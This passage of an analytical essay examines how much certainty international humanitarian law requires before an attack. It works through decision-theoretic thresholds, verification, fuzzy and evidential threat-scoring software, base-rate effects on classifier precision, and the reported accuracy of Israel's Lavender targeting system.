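That possibility is the main objection to pure balancing raised by the law professor Adil Haque, who also wrote the Just Security essay. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues that balancing would permit soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. When C = B/4, for example, balancing lets a soldier aim at a man who is 80 per cent likely to be a civilian. For a more valuable target, with B at 20 times C, the threshold is below 0.05. Haque thinks balancing wrongly ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die, and the moral difference between killing civilians intentionally and killing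 them unintentionally.

Under Haque's alternative, a soldier may not attack anyone whom the soldier believes to be a civilian or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Schmitt and Schauss recount his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident" that they are. Reasonable belief alone is enough only if they seem about to attack a substantially larger group.

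If the floor is 0.5, an attacker needs a probability above both 0.5 and C/(B + C). The floor matters only when the harm of a mistake (C) is smaller than the benefit of a correct attack (B), because otherwise C/(B + C) is already at least 0.5. In the last row of the table, the floor raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. Haque also gives killing more weight than letting die. If B and C are equal but killing counts for three times as much, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

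If the guards at the barracks think there is a 40 per cent chance that the truck driver is a bomber, the floor forbids them to shoot, even though many people would die in two out of five such cases. The guards could try a barrier or a warning, but sometimes there will be no time for either. People who find it obvious that the guards may shoot have a reason to reject an absolute floor.

Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings ideas from outside the law into it. This objection is fair against the extra weight on killing, which the treaty does not mention, but less persuasive against the floor. Article 50(1) requires attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt, and it is hard to see how they could comply while attacking someone they think is probably a civilian. Schmitt has also supported something close to a floor. His 2016 proposal with Hathaway and Lederman, which he quoted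 again in Articles of War in 2023, would presume civilian status whenever the preponderance of evidence points that way.

In a later book, Haque divides the floor of reasonable belief into two conditions, as Schmitt and Schauss report. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, would replace this with a preponderance of the evidence, because relying on beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. Ferzan also argues that the difference between killing and letting die is counted twice if it is weighed again above the floor, and that even without double counting, it would matter little among soldiers who owe special duties to one another.

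Premise 2 is easier to defend on Ferzan's version, because a probability above 0.5 satisfies a preponderance standard. Haque's second condition requires more. Suppose one analyst puts the chance that a house is a headquarters at 0.8 based on one informant's report, and another reaches 0.8 after two days of video and several intercepts. A single new report could change the first estimate a lot but would hardly change the second. If Haque is right, the first estimate may not justify an attack even where the second would, so the attacker needs to know both the probability and how much evidence supports it.

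### Whether decision theory needs a floor

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, shares much of Haque's moral outlook but distrusts thresholds. Both are deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. In *In dubious battle*, Lazar (2018) considers requiring something like the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt before killing, and concludes that the approach faces "insurmountable obstacles". He finds decision theory more promising.

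In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar gives two arguments against attaching special importance to any particular level of probability, such as Haque's 50 per cent line. One is that the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 35 per cent chance that a man is planting a bomb and a 25 per cent chance that he is a lookout for people who are. He is then 60 per cent likely to be a lawful target, which is above the line, although neither possibility reaches it alone. This argument has limited force against a legal minimum, because the law already supplies the division that matters, between lawful targets and everyone else. It works better against a rule that lets people ignore remote risks, since almost any risk becomes remote if someone splits it finely enough.

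The other argument is about where moral reasons belong in the calculation. An expected value is a probability multiplied by a value, so changing the values can produce any verdict that comes from treating certain probabilities as special. Lazar thinks moral reasons belong in the values. For example, he holds that killing an innocent person in war is a more serious wrong the more likely it was, at the time, that the victim was innocent, because taking the bigger risk shows more disrespect. On that view, C grows as p falls.

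Letting C grow with the risk that the target is a civilian can have much the same effect as a floor. Suppose B is 4 and C starts at 1, which gives a threshold of 0.2 if C stays fixed. If C instead rises by 0.8 for every ten percentage points of that risk, the threshold rises to about 0.54. But a large enough gain, B, can still lower it. If B were 20 times as great, the threshold would drop to about 0.09, and the soldier could again attack someone who was almost certainly a civilian.

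So Haque and Lazar could agree about most ordinary cases. They can differ over whether any gain, however large, could justify deliberately attacking someone who is probably a civilian. The wording of Article 50(1) supports Haque's position, since it makes no exception for valuable targets, although the British reservation leaves some room for an exception where troops are in danger. In either case, passing the threshold makes an attack permissible, but the law of targeting never requires one.

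### Who decides what a mistake costs

Choosing B and C means comparing a military gain with the life of someone who may be a civilian, and many people doubt that the two can be compared. Delegates at the conference that drafted the Protocol raised the same objection to proportionality. Lazar replies that if two things cannot be compared, then even a tiny chance of one cannot be compared with the other. Nobody could then reason about any choice that carried a slight risk to both. Soldiers already make this comparison, even if unspoken, when they decide under uncertainty whether to fire.

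No treaty sets the ratio. Schmitt and Schauss leave the judgement to the "reasonable" commander and others who plan and carry out attacks. In practice, governments settle part of it in advance through rules of engagement and policies such as near certainty, and commanders settle the rest when they approve a target. The resulting ratios can differ enormously. Lieutenant Colonel Christian Cabaniss, a Marine officer whom Corn cites, described a new mission of restraint in Afghanistan by saying that killing a thousand Taliban would be a loss if two civilians died in the process. Taken literally, this makes C more than 500 times B and puts the threshold above 0.998. Cabaniss was talking about winning over the population and surely did not intend a calculation, but a commander with a different strategy could need much less certainty to fire on the same farmer, given the same evidence.

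Software can set the ratio without any commander noticing. If a decision-support system shows its users only candidates that score above 0.8, and the score is a probability, the cut-off implies that a mistaken attack is four times as bad as a correct one is good. The engineer may have picked 0.8 only to keep the list manageable. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that military use of AI tends to make the indeterminate parts of targeting law more mechanical and objective. A fixed cut-off does this to the acceptable level of doubt, setting the same level whether the potential target is a senior commander or a cook. Lazar has a related worry about artificial agents in general. Their designers already build on decision theory, and he thinks that without a version that respects moral constraints, the agents will all be consequentialists, judging acts only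 by their outcomes.

If nobody states B and C, a reviewer cannot tell whether a probability of 0.8 was high enough, and an attacker can later defend almost any probability by saying that the target was valuable. The Just Security essay points out that the coalition's report on the Razzo strike did not describe what military value the coalition saw in the two houses, which it had left alone for weeks without significant disadvantage. A mistake could destroy two family homes and kill at least seven men, and perhaps others inside. Because the report did not state B, a reviewer could not weigh that harm against the value of the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection will gradually weaken if states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. That decline is hard to detect when nobody has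 recorded how bad a mistake would have to be to rule out the attack.

Writing the values down has its own danger. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the use of numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI systems. It argues that relying too heavily on computational models can displace qualitative judgement and make civilian harm seem normal. This is a good reason to distrust a value of C given to two decimal places, but a weaker objection to a commander who records, with reasons, that a mistake here would be about five times as bad as letting this particular man go. A reviewer can challenge that judgement, unlike a cut-off hidden in a settings file.

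### When another look is worth the cost

Schmitt and Schauss argue that an attacker who is certain enough to strike must still use feasible means of verification to resolve any remaining doubt that is more than speculative. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, lawyers have written much more about how much certainty an attacker needs than about how to reach it.

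Decision theory has a standard way to value further information. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) defines the value of a piece of information as the reduction in loss from deciding with it instead of without it. A source is worth obtaining only if that value is expected to exceed the cost of obtaining it. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (Robinson, 2021) applies a similar idea so that intelligence analysts can request the material most likely to change their conclusions.

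Suppose p is 0.9, B is 1 and C is 5. The threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83, so p is above it. A perfect check is available at a loss of 0.1.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | | 0 |
| Attack now | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 | 0.4 |
| Check, then attack only if the target is lawful | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 | 0.8 |

Attacking now is better than holding fire, but checking first is twice as good as attacking now. The check removes a 10 per cent chance of an error that carries a loss of 5, so it would be worth doing as long as checking itself loses less than 0.5. An attacker who looks only at the threshold would fire without checking.

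A check also helps an attacker whose probability is below the threshold. At a probability of 0.7, the same attacker should hold fire, because attacking has an expected value of minus 0.8. With the check, the attacker can strike in the seven cases out of ten where the target is lawful, for an expected value of 0.6. A perfect check is worth most when the probability is right at the threshold, because the choice between attacking and holding fire is closest there.

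Real checks are imperfect. If the probability is again 0.9, and a second drone pass recognizes 80 per cent of civilians but mistakes 10 per cent of lawful targets for civilians, the plan is worth 0.61, still well above 0.4. A check that cannot change the decision is worth nothing, however long it takes. The gate footage in the Razzo case was such a check. The Just Security essay draws from it the practical rule that attackers should look for evidence that is inconsistent with the target being civilian.

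Delay reduces the value of checking. Suppose a lawful target has a 20 per cent chance of escaping while the attacker checks, but a civilian would stay. The plan is then worth 0.62. An attacker who waited just as long without checking would end up with 0.22 instead of 0.4, and so loses 0.18 through delay alone. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) calls this loss the expected cost of delayed action. The information still adds 0.5, as before, and the check still subtracts 0.1. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), a mathematical study of decisions in which some options expire, likewise separates what an agent gains by learning more from what it loses by waiting. In this example, attacking at once becomes the better choice only when the chance of escape exceeds about 44 per cent, so a vague fear that the target might get away would not be enough.

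Getting information can also be dangerous, and *Taxonomy, Structure, and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning* (2013) counts that danger as part of its cost. If sending a patrol to look carries a 2 per cent chance of losing a soldier, and the attacker counts that loss as 5, the same as a mistaken attack, the value of checking first falls by 0.1 to 0.7. At an 8 per cent chance, checking and attacking are worth the same. If the commander counts the loss of a soldier as twice as bad, they are worth the same at 4 per cent. The result therefore depends on another value that somebody has to choose. Sometimes a small movement brings a better view at little risk. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026), which lists target identification among the problems its mathematics covers, includes agents that change position to see better before committing themselves. The officer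 who reviewed the Paktika shooting thought that the commander should have done much the same.

Lawyers disagree about how much risk the verification duty requires soldiers to accept. Some hold that any increase in risk to the attacking force makes a precaution infeasible, a position Schmitt and Schauss call extreme. They consider a precaution infeasible only if its military drawbacks, weighted by their probability, are excessive in relation to the civilian harm at risk, and they take "excessive" to mean a significant imbalance. This test is stricter on attackers than a simple comparison of expected values. In the example, a check with a military drawback of 0.6 would fail the simple comparison, because it averts an expected harm of only 0.5. But 0.6 is not significantly more than 0.5, so on their reading the attacker would still have to make the check. Haque sets a higher standard, under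 which soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and must hold their fire if they cannot or will not.

Information also goes out of date. Suppose the house in the target file had a 0.9 probability of being a headquarters when analysts last looked, and that on each later day there is a 5 per cent chance that the fighters have moved out and a family has moved in. After one day the probability is about 0.86, still above the threshold of 0.83. After two days it is 0.81, and the attack is no longer justified, even though nobody has learned anything new about the house. The result of a check goes out of date in the same way. If two days pass between a perfect check and the strike, the value of checking first falls from 0.8 to about 0.27, which is less than the value of attacking at once. The best time for a last check is therefore just before the weapon is released.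 NATO's procedure has the crew identify the target again at that point, but this protects the family only if the crew checks who is in the house now, as well as whether it is the house in the file.

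## Vague categories and uncertain facts

The threshold formula requires a probability that the target is lawful, but some doubts do not provide one. Suppose a drone crew is watching two men. One is digging beside a road, as Mohamed was. The law on his case is clear, but the crew cannot tell whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. The other is carrying bread to a group of fighters. The crew has watched him do this every evening for a week and has no reason to think he does anything else for them. The crew knows the facts of his case but does not know whether they count as "direct participation".

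A better camera might settle the first doubt but not the second. The ICRC observes in its guidance on direct participation that civilians have always contributed to the general war effort, for example by supplying food, shelter and equipment, and that they typically did so far from the battlefield. Delivering bread to a village kitchen fits that description, but delivering it to men in a firing position so that they can go on shooting fits less well. A series of tiny changes leads from one case to the other. If no single one of these changes can turn a civilian into a participant, it seems that no number of them can. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the sorites paradox.

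### Degrees of fit

Fuzzy logic handles such terms by letting a statement be partly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* traces it to Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets, which gives each object a degree of membership in a category, typically a number from 0 to 1, to measure how well it fits. An aircraft at 300 km/h might be "fast" to degree 0.1 and one at 900 km/h to degree 0.8, even if the radar measures both speeds perfectly. Similarly, each step up the hill could make "he is participating directly" slightly truer, without any single step making it true.

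A probability differs from a degree of membership in a vague category. *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers* retells an example by Bezdek, who writes on fuzzy models. Somebody dying of thirst finds two labelled bottles. The first has a membership of 0.9 in the class of non-poisonous drinking water. The second has a 90 per cent probability of being pure water and a 10 per cent probability of being poison. The first might contain swamp water, nasty but close to drinkable, while the second would kill one drinker in ten. Likewise, a man with a membership of 0.9 in "fighter" might stand guard and carry ammunition but never shoot, while a man with a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter may turn out to be an ordinary farmer.

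Some statisticians and engineers think the contrast is overdrawn. Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, reply to Bezdek that probability can serve much the same purpose as membership. Mei, in *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier*, starts from a common view that a degree of membership is a conditional probability. On that view, "fast to degree 0.8" could mean that, given a speed of 900 km/h, there is an 80 per cent chance that an observer would call the aircraft fast. This interpretation is reasonable, but the probability still concerns how people use a word and doesn't measure how likely the aircraft is to attack.

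### How a fuzzy threat score works

Tuncer and Cirpan's *Adaptive fuzzy based threat evaluation method for air and missile defense systems* describes fuzzy rules as widely used in decision-support systems for air defence. Designers first define terms like "fast", "low" and "closing" as fuzzy sets, so the software can convert measured speed, altitude and heading into degrees of membership. They then write if-then rules, such as "if the aircraft is fast and closing, the threat is high". The software works out how far each rule's conditions hold and combines the conclusions into one score.

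Suppose an aircraft is "fast" to degree 0.8 and "closing" to degree 0.6, because its course will take it somewhat to one side of the defended airfield. Under the minimum rule, it is "fast and closing" to the lower degree, 0.6. Suppose it is also flying "high" to degree 0.2, and a second rule makes the threat low if an aircraft is flying high. If the designers give a high threat 90 points and a low threat 10, the weighted average is (0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 10) / (0.6 + 0.2), or 70 points.

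Neither the 0.6 nor the 70 measures the probability that the aircraft is hostile. An airliner descending towards a nearby airport could be fast and closing to the same degrees, and the software would give it the same score. The result also depends on which formula the designers use to combine the two degrees, although their choice has no effect on how likely the aircraft is to attack. Multiplying the degrees gives 0.48, while the Łukasiewicz formula, which adds them and subtracts 1, gives 0.4.

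Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, give a more general reason for distinguishing fuzzy degrees from probabilities. Fuzzy logic computes the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone, but the probability of A and B also depends on how the two are related. If there is an 80 per cent chance that an aircraft is fast and a 60 per cent chance that it is closing, the chance that it is both can be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. The minimum rule, which takes the lower of the two figures, always gives the highest value in the possible range, in this case 60 per cent.

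The 0.6 can still measure how far officers agree on a description. Suppose 80 of 100 officers would call the aircraft fast and 60 would call it closing. If the officers differ only in how strict they are with words, the 60 who accept "closing" are all among the 80 who accept "fast", so 60 accept both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this idea as voting semantics. An operator who read the 0.6 as a probability of hostility, with a firing threshold of 0.5, would fire on the airliner.

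### What the published tests measured

Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, describes a system of this kind. Its inputs are range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, type of aircraft and presumed intent, such as strike or reconnaissance. These allow 1,215 rules. Das wrote a small set based on "intuitive and expert considerations", had the software interpolate the others, and tuned the rules in simulation. Users also enter a "conflict level" between 0 for peacetime and 1 for full-scale war, which affects how strongly an aircraft counts as belonging to each class of intent, so changing this setting can change the apparent intent of the same aircraft on the same course.

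Das tested the system on a simulated raid by fighters, bombers and missiles over an area 200 kilometres square. It ranked fast, close and very lethal targets above slow and distant ones, as its rules specified, and users found its reasoning logical. But the raid Das describes included no airliners on ordinary flights, and Das left the identification of friend and foe for later work. So the simulation showed that the system could rank attackers by urgency, but not how often it would produce a false positive.

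*Target threat assessment using fuzzy sets theory* reports accurate and reliable results for a system with eleven inputs, in one synthetic scenario and four dynamic ones. Adding inputs makes fuzzy systems harder to build because the number of possible rules grows exponentially. With three labels per input, six inputs allow 729 combinations and eleven allow 177,147. Tuncer and Cirpan add that designers must tune the rules by hand until the system gives the results they expect. A system tuned this way will agree with its designers, which is useful if they are right about the threat but is weak evidence that they are.

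### Missing information and balanced evidence

Fuzzy membership does not account for missing facts, and a single probability can hide how many are missing. The two analysts who both put the chance of a headquarters at 0.8, one from an informant's report and the other after two days of video, could show how their evidence differs by giving ranges. The first might give 0.4 to 0.95 and the second 0.75 to 0.85.

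Belief functions, from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, are one way to construct such ranges. The analyst distributes a total weight of 1 among the possibilities and can leave some of it uncommitted. The weight given to "hostile" is the bottom of its range, and adding the uncommitted weight gives the top.

Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, apply this method to encounters between aircraft. One of their rules concerns identification friend or foe, a radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer correctly. They assume, for illustration, that an aircraft that fails to answer is non-friendly in 10 to 30 per cent of cases. The rule therefore gives a weight of 0.1 to "non-friendly" and 0.7 to "friendly", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted.

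| Evidence | Non-friendly | Friendly | Uncommitted | Range for "non-friendly" | As one probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No answer to the signal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |

The ranges in the first two rows are as different as they could be, which shows what belief functions add, but the last column shows how easily that difference disappears. Benavoli and colleagues hold that nobody can use belief functions directly to make a decision, so their system converts them into ordinary probabilities by sharing the uncommitted weight equally among the possibilities it covers. On their threat scale of 0 to 10, having no information at all gives each level a probability of one eleventh, which makes a threat of 6 or more about 45 per cent likely. A commander who sees only that figure cannot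 tell that the system has no information about the aircraft.

Combining evidence can also introduce errors. Benavoli and colleagues use the same 10 to 30 per cent for an aircraft that is not following a filed flight plan. If an aircraft neither answers the signal nor follows a plan, combining just these two pieces of evidence by Dempster's standard formula gives about 6 to 10 per cent, so the two warning signs together make the aircraft look safer than either does alone. The low percentages presumably reflect that most silent aircraft are friendly, which the formula counts twice. The system's published tests used invented inputs for a hypothetical intruder, so they could show whether its output matched its designers' intuitions but not how often it would be right about real aircraft.

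When a person's conduct is uncertain, as with the man by the road, the doubt rule supports holding fire whether the crew has no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. But the converted figure of 0.5 would pass a threshold of 0.2, so a crew that relied on it could attack a man it knew nothing about. Even the American standard forbids that, because the attack would rest on speculation. Almost any observation might help a crew that has no evidence, but a crew with balanced evidence needs one that would distinguish a bomb from a ditch, and watching him dig for another hour may not provide it.

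When the evidence supports a range of probabilities, a cautious attacker could compare the lower end of the range with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the two days of video would then justify an attack on the house and the informant's report would not, although both analysts said 0.8. This approach fits the wording of the doubt rule well, but it can be too strict in an emergency. If the guards outside a barracks can say only that the chance of a truck bomb is between 0.1 and 0.9, they would not be allowed to shoot, even at a threshold of 0.2.

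### Turning direct participation into criteria

The man with the bread raises a different problem for the doubt rule, because Article 50(1) covers doubt about whether a person is a civilian, and he clearly is one. The crew must decide whether he has lost his protection. The ICRC's guidance refers to civilians "who are presumed not to directly participate in hostilities", which suggests that borderline conduct should remain protected. An army with a broader definition of direct participation could reply that there is no doubt about him under its own manual, so the presumption does not apply. The doubt rule cannot settle which definition is correct.

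States and experts disagree about the definition. The ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, sets three conditions. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and it must have a "belligerent nexus", meaning roughly that the person acts to support one side against the other. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts this guidance with the American *Law of War Manual*, whose approach is to consider everything relevant. A set of conditions is easier to turn into software than that approach, but it may leave out something that matters in a particular case.

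In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, an earlier version of the similarly titled 2025 work, Vestner (2024) expects armies to convert the law's qualitative terms into quantities anyway, because software needs numbers and precise limits. Vestner thinks observers can establish harm and causation objectively but have trouble with the belligerent nexus, because it is closely tied to the person's apparent intent. Armies will therefore probably infer participation from observable behaviour, such as movements and contacts, and define in advance which patterns count. Vestner compares this to "signature strikes", in which forces attack people who fit a behavioural profile without knowing who they are.

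The bread carrier is a reason to question part of this. A camera can record that the bread arrives and that the fighters later shoot at someone. But the dispute is over whether the bread caused the harm *directly*, and measuring his route, his load or the number of his visits cannot settle that. Those measurements can serve as proxies only after someone has answered the question.

Human Rights Watch, in a 2012 report that Vestner cites, took the opposing view that nobody can quantify the targeting rules, so human operators will always have to make these decisions. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, try to show that programmers can at least write the rules down. In their formal version of proportionality, the software divides expected civilian harm by military advantage and classes the attack as legal if the result does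 not exceed a set limit. They do not say how to build the parts that would measure harm or advantage, which is most of the difficulty.

Their work also shows how code can add to the law by accident. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the Protocol requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Kwik and colleagues write this as a comparison of two targets. The software selects the first if the advantages are similar and the first involves less harm, and otherwise it selects the second. Read literally, "otherwise" includes cases where the advantages are not similar, so the software could choose the second target even when it is less valuable and more dangerous to civilians. The treaty provision doesn't cover such cases, but a program has to produce some result for them. This error is easy to correct because the formula is published.

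### From a degree to a decision

Even if a man participates in hostilities to degree 0.4, an attacker must either attack him or not. Somebody therefore has to decide at what degree protection ends, and that decision is a legal ruling on every similar case. A graded score cannot determine where the line should be, but it can help before that point. For example, it could be used to send borderline cases to a lawyer while analysts deal with the clear ones.

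Doubt about the facts and doubt about the law carry very different risks, even if both are expressed as probabilities. If 70 out of 100 experts thought a court would class the bread carrier as a direct participant, a lawyer might argue that the crew could treat him as 70 per cent likely to be a lawful target and apply the threshold as usual. That would treat the two risks as equal. Suppose an army attacks 100 men who dig beside roads, each with a 70 per cent chance of planting a bomb. If the estimates are sound, about 30 of the dead will be civilians who were doing nothing hostile. Now suppose it attacks 100 men for carrying bread, on a reading of the law that has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Either all 100 were lawful targets or none were. Better surveillance would reduce errors about what the men were doing, but not errors about the law.

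Premise 2 therefore holds for the man by the road, because a probability can express the crew's uncertainty. For the man with the bread, it holds only once someone with the authority to interpret the law has set the boundary of the legal category. The remaining questions, such as whether the sack contains bread, are then factual, and a probability can express the uncertainty about them.

The people who draw the line may not realize they are doing so. A contractor labelling drone footage to train a model might mark everyone who brings supplies to fighters as "hostile", because the instructions offer only "hostile" and "civilian". The model will learn to classify such people as hostile. It might then give them a score of 0.9 and pass a test in which 90 per cent of them are labelled "hostile", because the test labels were produced under the same instructions. ("When a machine's confidence score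 can be trusted" covers whether scores are reliable even if the labels are taken as given.) Partly for this reason, Afina (2024) argues in *Combat Code Compliance* that legal compliance has to begin before deployment, with the data and the design.

A government could instead publish its criteria for direct participation, so that lawyers and courts could challenge them. But applying them mechanically would still conflict with *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, the 2006 Targeted Killings judgment. In it, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch required the military to examine each case on its merits before an attack, and an independent investigation to do so afterwards. An investigator can do that only if a record shows which rule or label put the person on the list, and who chose it.

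Such choices can also carry over into later systems. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) presents a newer way to rank air threats, and takes its training data from a fuzzy system that Das described in 2014. The rules of that system also came from intuition and expert opinion. The new method uses the older system's output to set the weights for range, speed and intent, so Das's judgements about what looks threatening influence the new rankings.

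## Base rates and what an accuracy figure leaves out

Premise 3 is that an attacker can rely on the probability they have. For software, the evidence for this is often a single figure, such as "90 per cent accurate". The probability that someone the software flags is a fighter may be far lower than 90 per cent, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of lawful targets among all the people the software judges. People tend to neglect base rates even when they know them (see "How people judge whether a target is hostile").

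### How 90 per cent becomes 22

Two figures describe how well a classifier, meaning software that sorts cases into categories, tells fighters from civilians. Sensitivity is the share of fighters it flags, and specificity is the share of civilians it leaves unflagged. An attacker, however, needs to know its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters.

Suppose a territory has a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and lawful targets and the rest are protected civilians. A classifier labels 90 per cent of each group correctly.

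| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fighters** | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| **Civilians** | 97,000 | 873,000 | 970,000 |
| **Total** | 124,000 | 876,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 27,000 out of 124,000, or 22 per cent. Nearly four in five of the people on the list are civilians, because 10 per cent of a very large group is a larger number than 90 per cent of a small one. An army that attacked everyone on the list would fall well short of even Norway's "more likely than not" standard. The classifier is still useful because it raises the probability for each flagged person from 3 per cent to 22 per cent, which is a reason to investigate that person but not to shoot.

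Overall accuracy, the share of the one million judgements that are correct, is an even worse guide. It is 90 per cent here, but a program that flagged nobody would be correct in 97 per cent of cases.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same precision as a formula:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

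With the figures above, this is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.097), or about 0.22. When fighters are rare, raising specificity improves precision far more than raising sensitivity does. A classifier that caught every fighter but still wrongly flagged 10 per cent of civilians would have a precision of only 24 per cent. If specificity rises to 99 per cent instead, the number of flagged civilians falls to 9,700 and precision rises to 74 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision, the classifier could wrongly flag only 3,000 of the 970,000 civilians, a specificity of about 99.7 per cent.

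### Narrowing the search and adding sources

Other intelligence can improve precision without any change to the software. Suppose captured records narrow the search to 50,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters, a base rate of 40 per cent. The original classifier flags 18,000 of these fighters and 3,000 civilians, so its precision is 86 per cent. However, the search misses the 10,000 fighters outside the group.

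This assumes that the classifier works as well on the smaller group as on the whole population, which may not be true. If the records are used to select people who phone or live with known fighters, the civilians among them will be relatives and neighbours, whose data look much more like a fighter's. If specificity drops to 70 per cent for these people, the classifier flags 9,000 civilians and precision is 67 per cent. Even if the classifier works equally well on both groups, its scores may need correcting for the new base rate (see "When a machine's confidence score can be trusted").

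A second source can also help, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose the army lists only those of the million adults whom two classifiers both flag, each of them right 90 per cent of the time about both fighters and civilians. If their errors are independent, the second also flags 24,300 of the 27,000 fighters the first flagged, but only 9,700 of the 97,000 civilians, and precision rises to 71 per cent. But if both classifiers use the same phone records, the second might repeat half of the first one's mistakes. The list would then contain 24,300 fighters and 48,500 civilians, for a precision of 33 per cent, while an analyst who assumed independence would still report 71. The same problem arises when two human informants are repeating one rumour.

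### What is known about Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, is the best-known case of software searching a whole population for fighters. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the army used the system to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war in Gaza. The system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. People whose ratings passed a threshold became potential targets.

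Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90 per cent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and the army then approved its sweeping use. Officers no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence for suspected junior militants. One officer described spending "20 seconds" on each target to check that the person was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

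The Israeli military rejects this account. In a June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It says that a person's inclusion in the database is not sufficient grounds for an attack. An analyst must identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The statement gives no error rate for Lavender or for the analysts.

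The IDF describes what its procedures require and Abraham's sources describe what officers did, so these accounts could both be accurate if officers ignored the procedures. But the IDF and the sources also disagree about the software itself, and there other evidence counts against the IDF's description. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". A system that rates people by their resemblance to known militants does more than cross-reference files, and Human Rights Watch believes that the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or another built on the same technology.

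### What "90 per cent accurate" could mean

The 22 per cent calculation does not apply directly to Lavender. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that a military intelligence database lists 47,653 people in Gaza, about 2 per cent of the population, as active in the two armed wings. If Lavender had been right 90 per cent of the time about members and non-members alike, it would have flagged some 43,000 members and 225,000 other people. At its reported peak it had flagged 37,000 people in total, so the 90 per cent figure almost certainly does not mean that Lavender was right that often about both groups.

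A check on a random sample of *selected* people measures precision, which already reflects the base rate. Taken at face value, the figure means that nine in ten people on the list belonged there. On a list of 37,000, that leaves 3,700 who did not. It also implies that Lavender wrongly flagged fewer than two in a thousand non-members, a specificity above 99.8 per cent. That would be remarkable for software working from phone records and social contacts in a war zone. Either the system was very good or the check was lenient, and there are several reasons to suspect that the check was lenient.

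The word "affiliation" is ambiguous. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer or civil defence worker could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. If the checkers counted such people as correct, and they made up a fifth of the 90 per cent judged correct, only 72 per cent of those on the list were members of an armed wing. One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". Another source, a senior officer, took the remaining 10 per cent to be people outside the military wing, which suggests a stricter test. It is unclear from the published account which test the checkers applied.

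It also does not establish how they knew which ratings were correct. If they looked at the same intercepts and contacts that had produced the rating, they measured how often an analyst agreed with the software. Both could misclassify a civilian whose phone records looked suspicious. Human Rights Watch also points out that the tool in the 2023 presentation used "positive unlabelled learning", which trains software on known members of a group and on many people whose status is unconfirmed. When the software flags one of the unconfirmed people, its developers cannot tell from the training data whether that person is a militant. Human Rights Watch considers the method inadequate for identifying lawful targets. It might still be useful for generating leads, but measuring its precision requires separate, reliable information about the people it flags.

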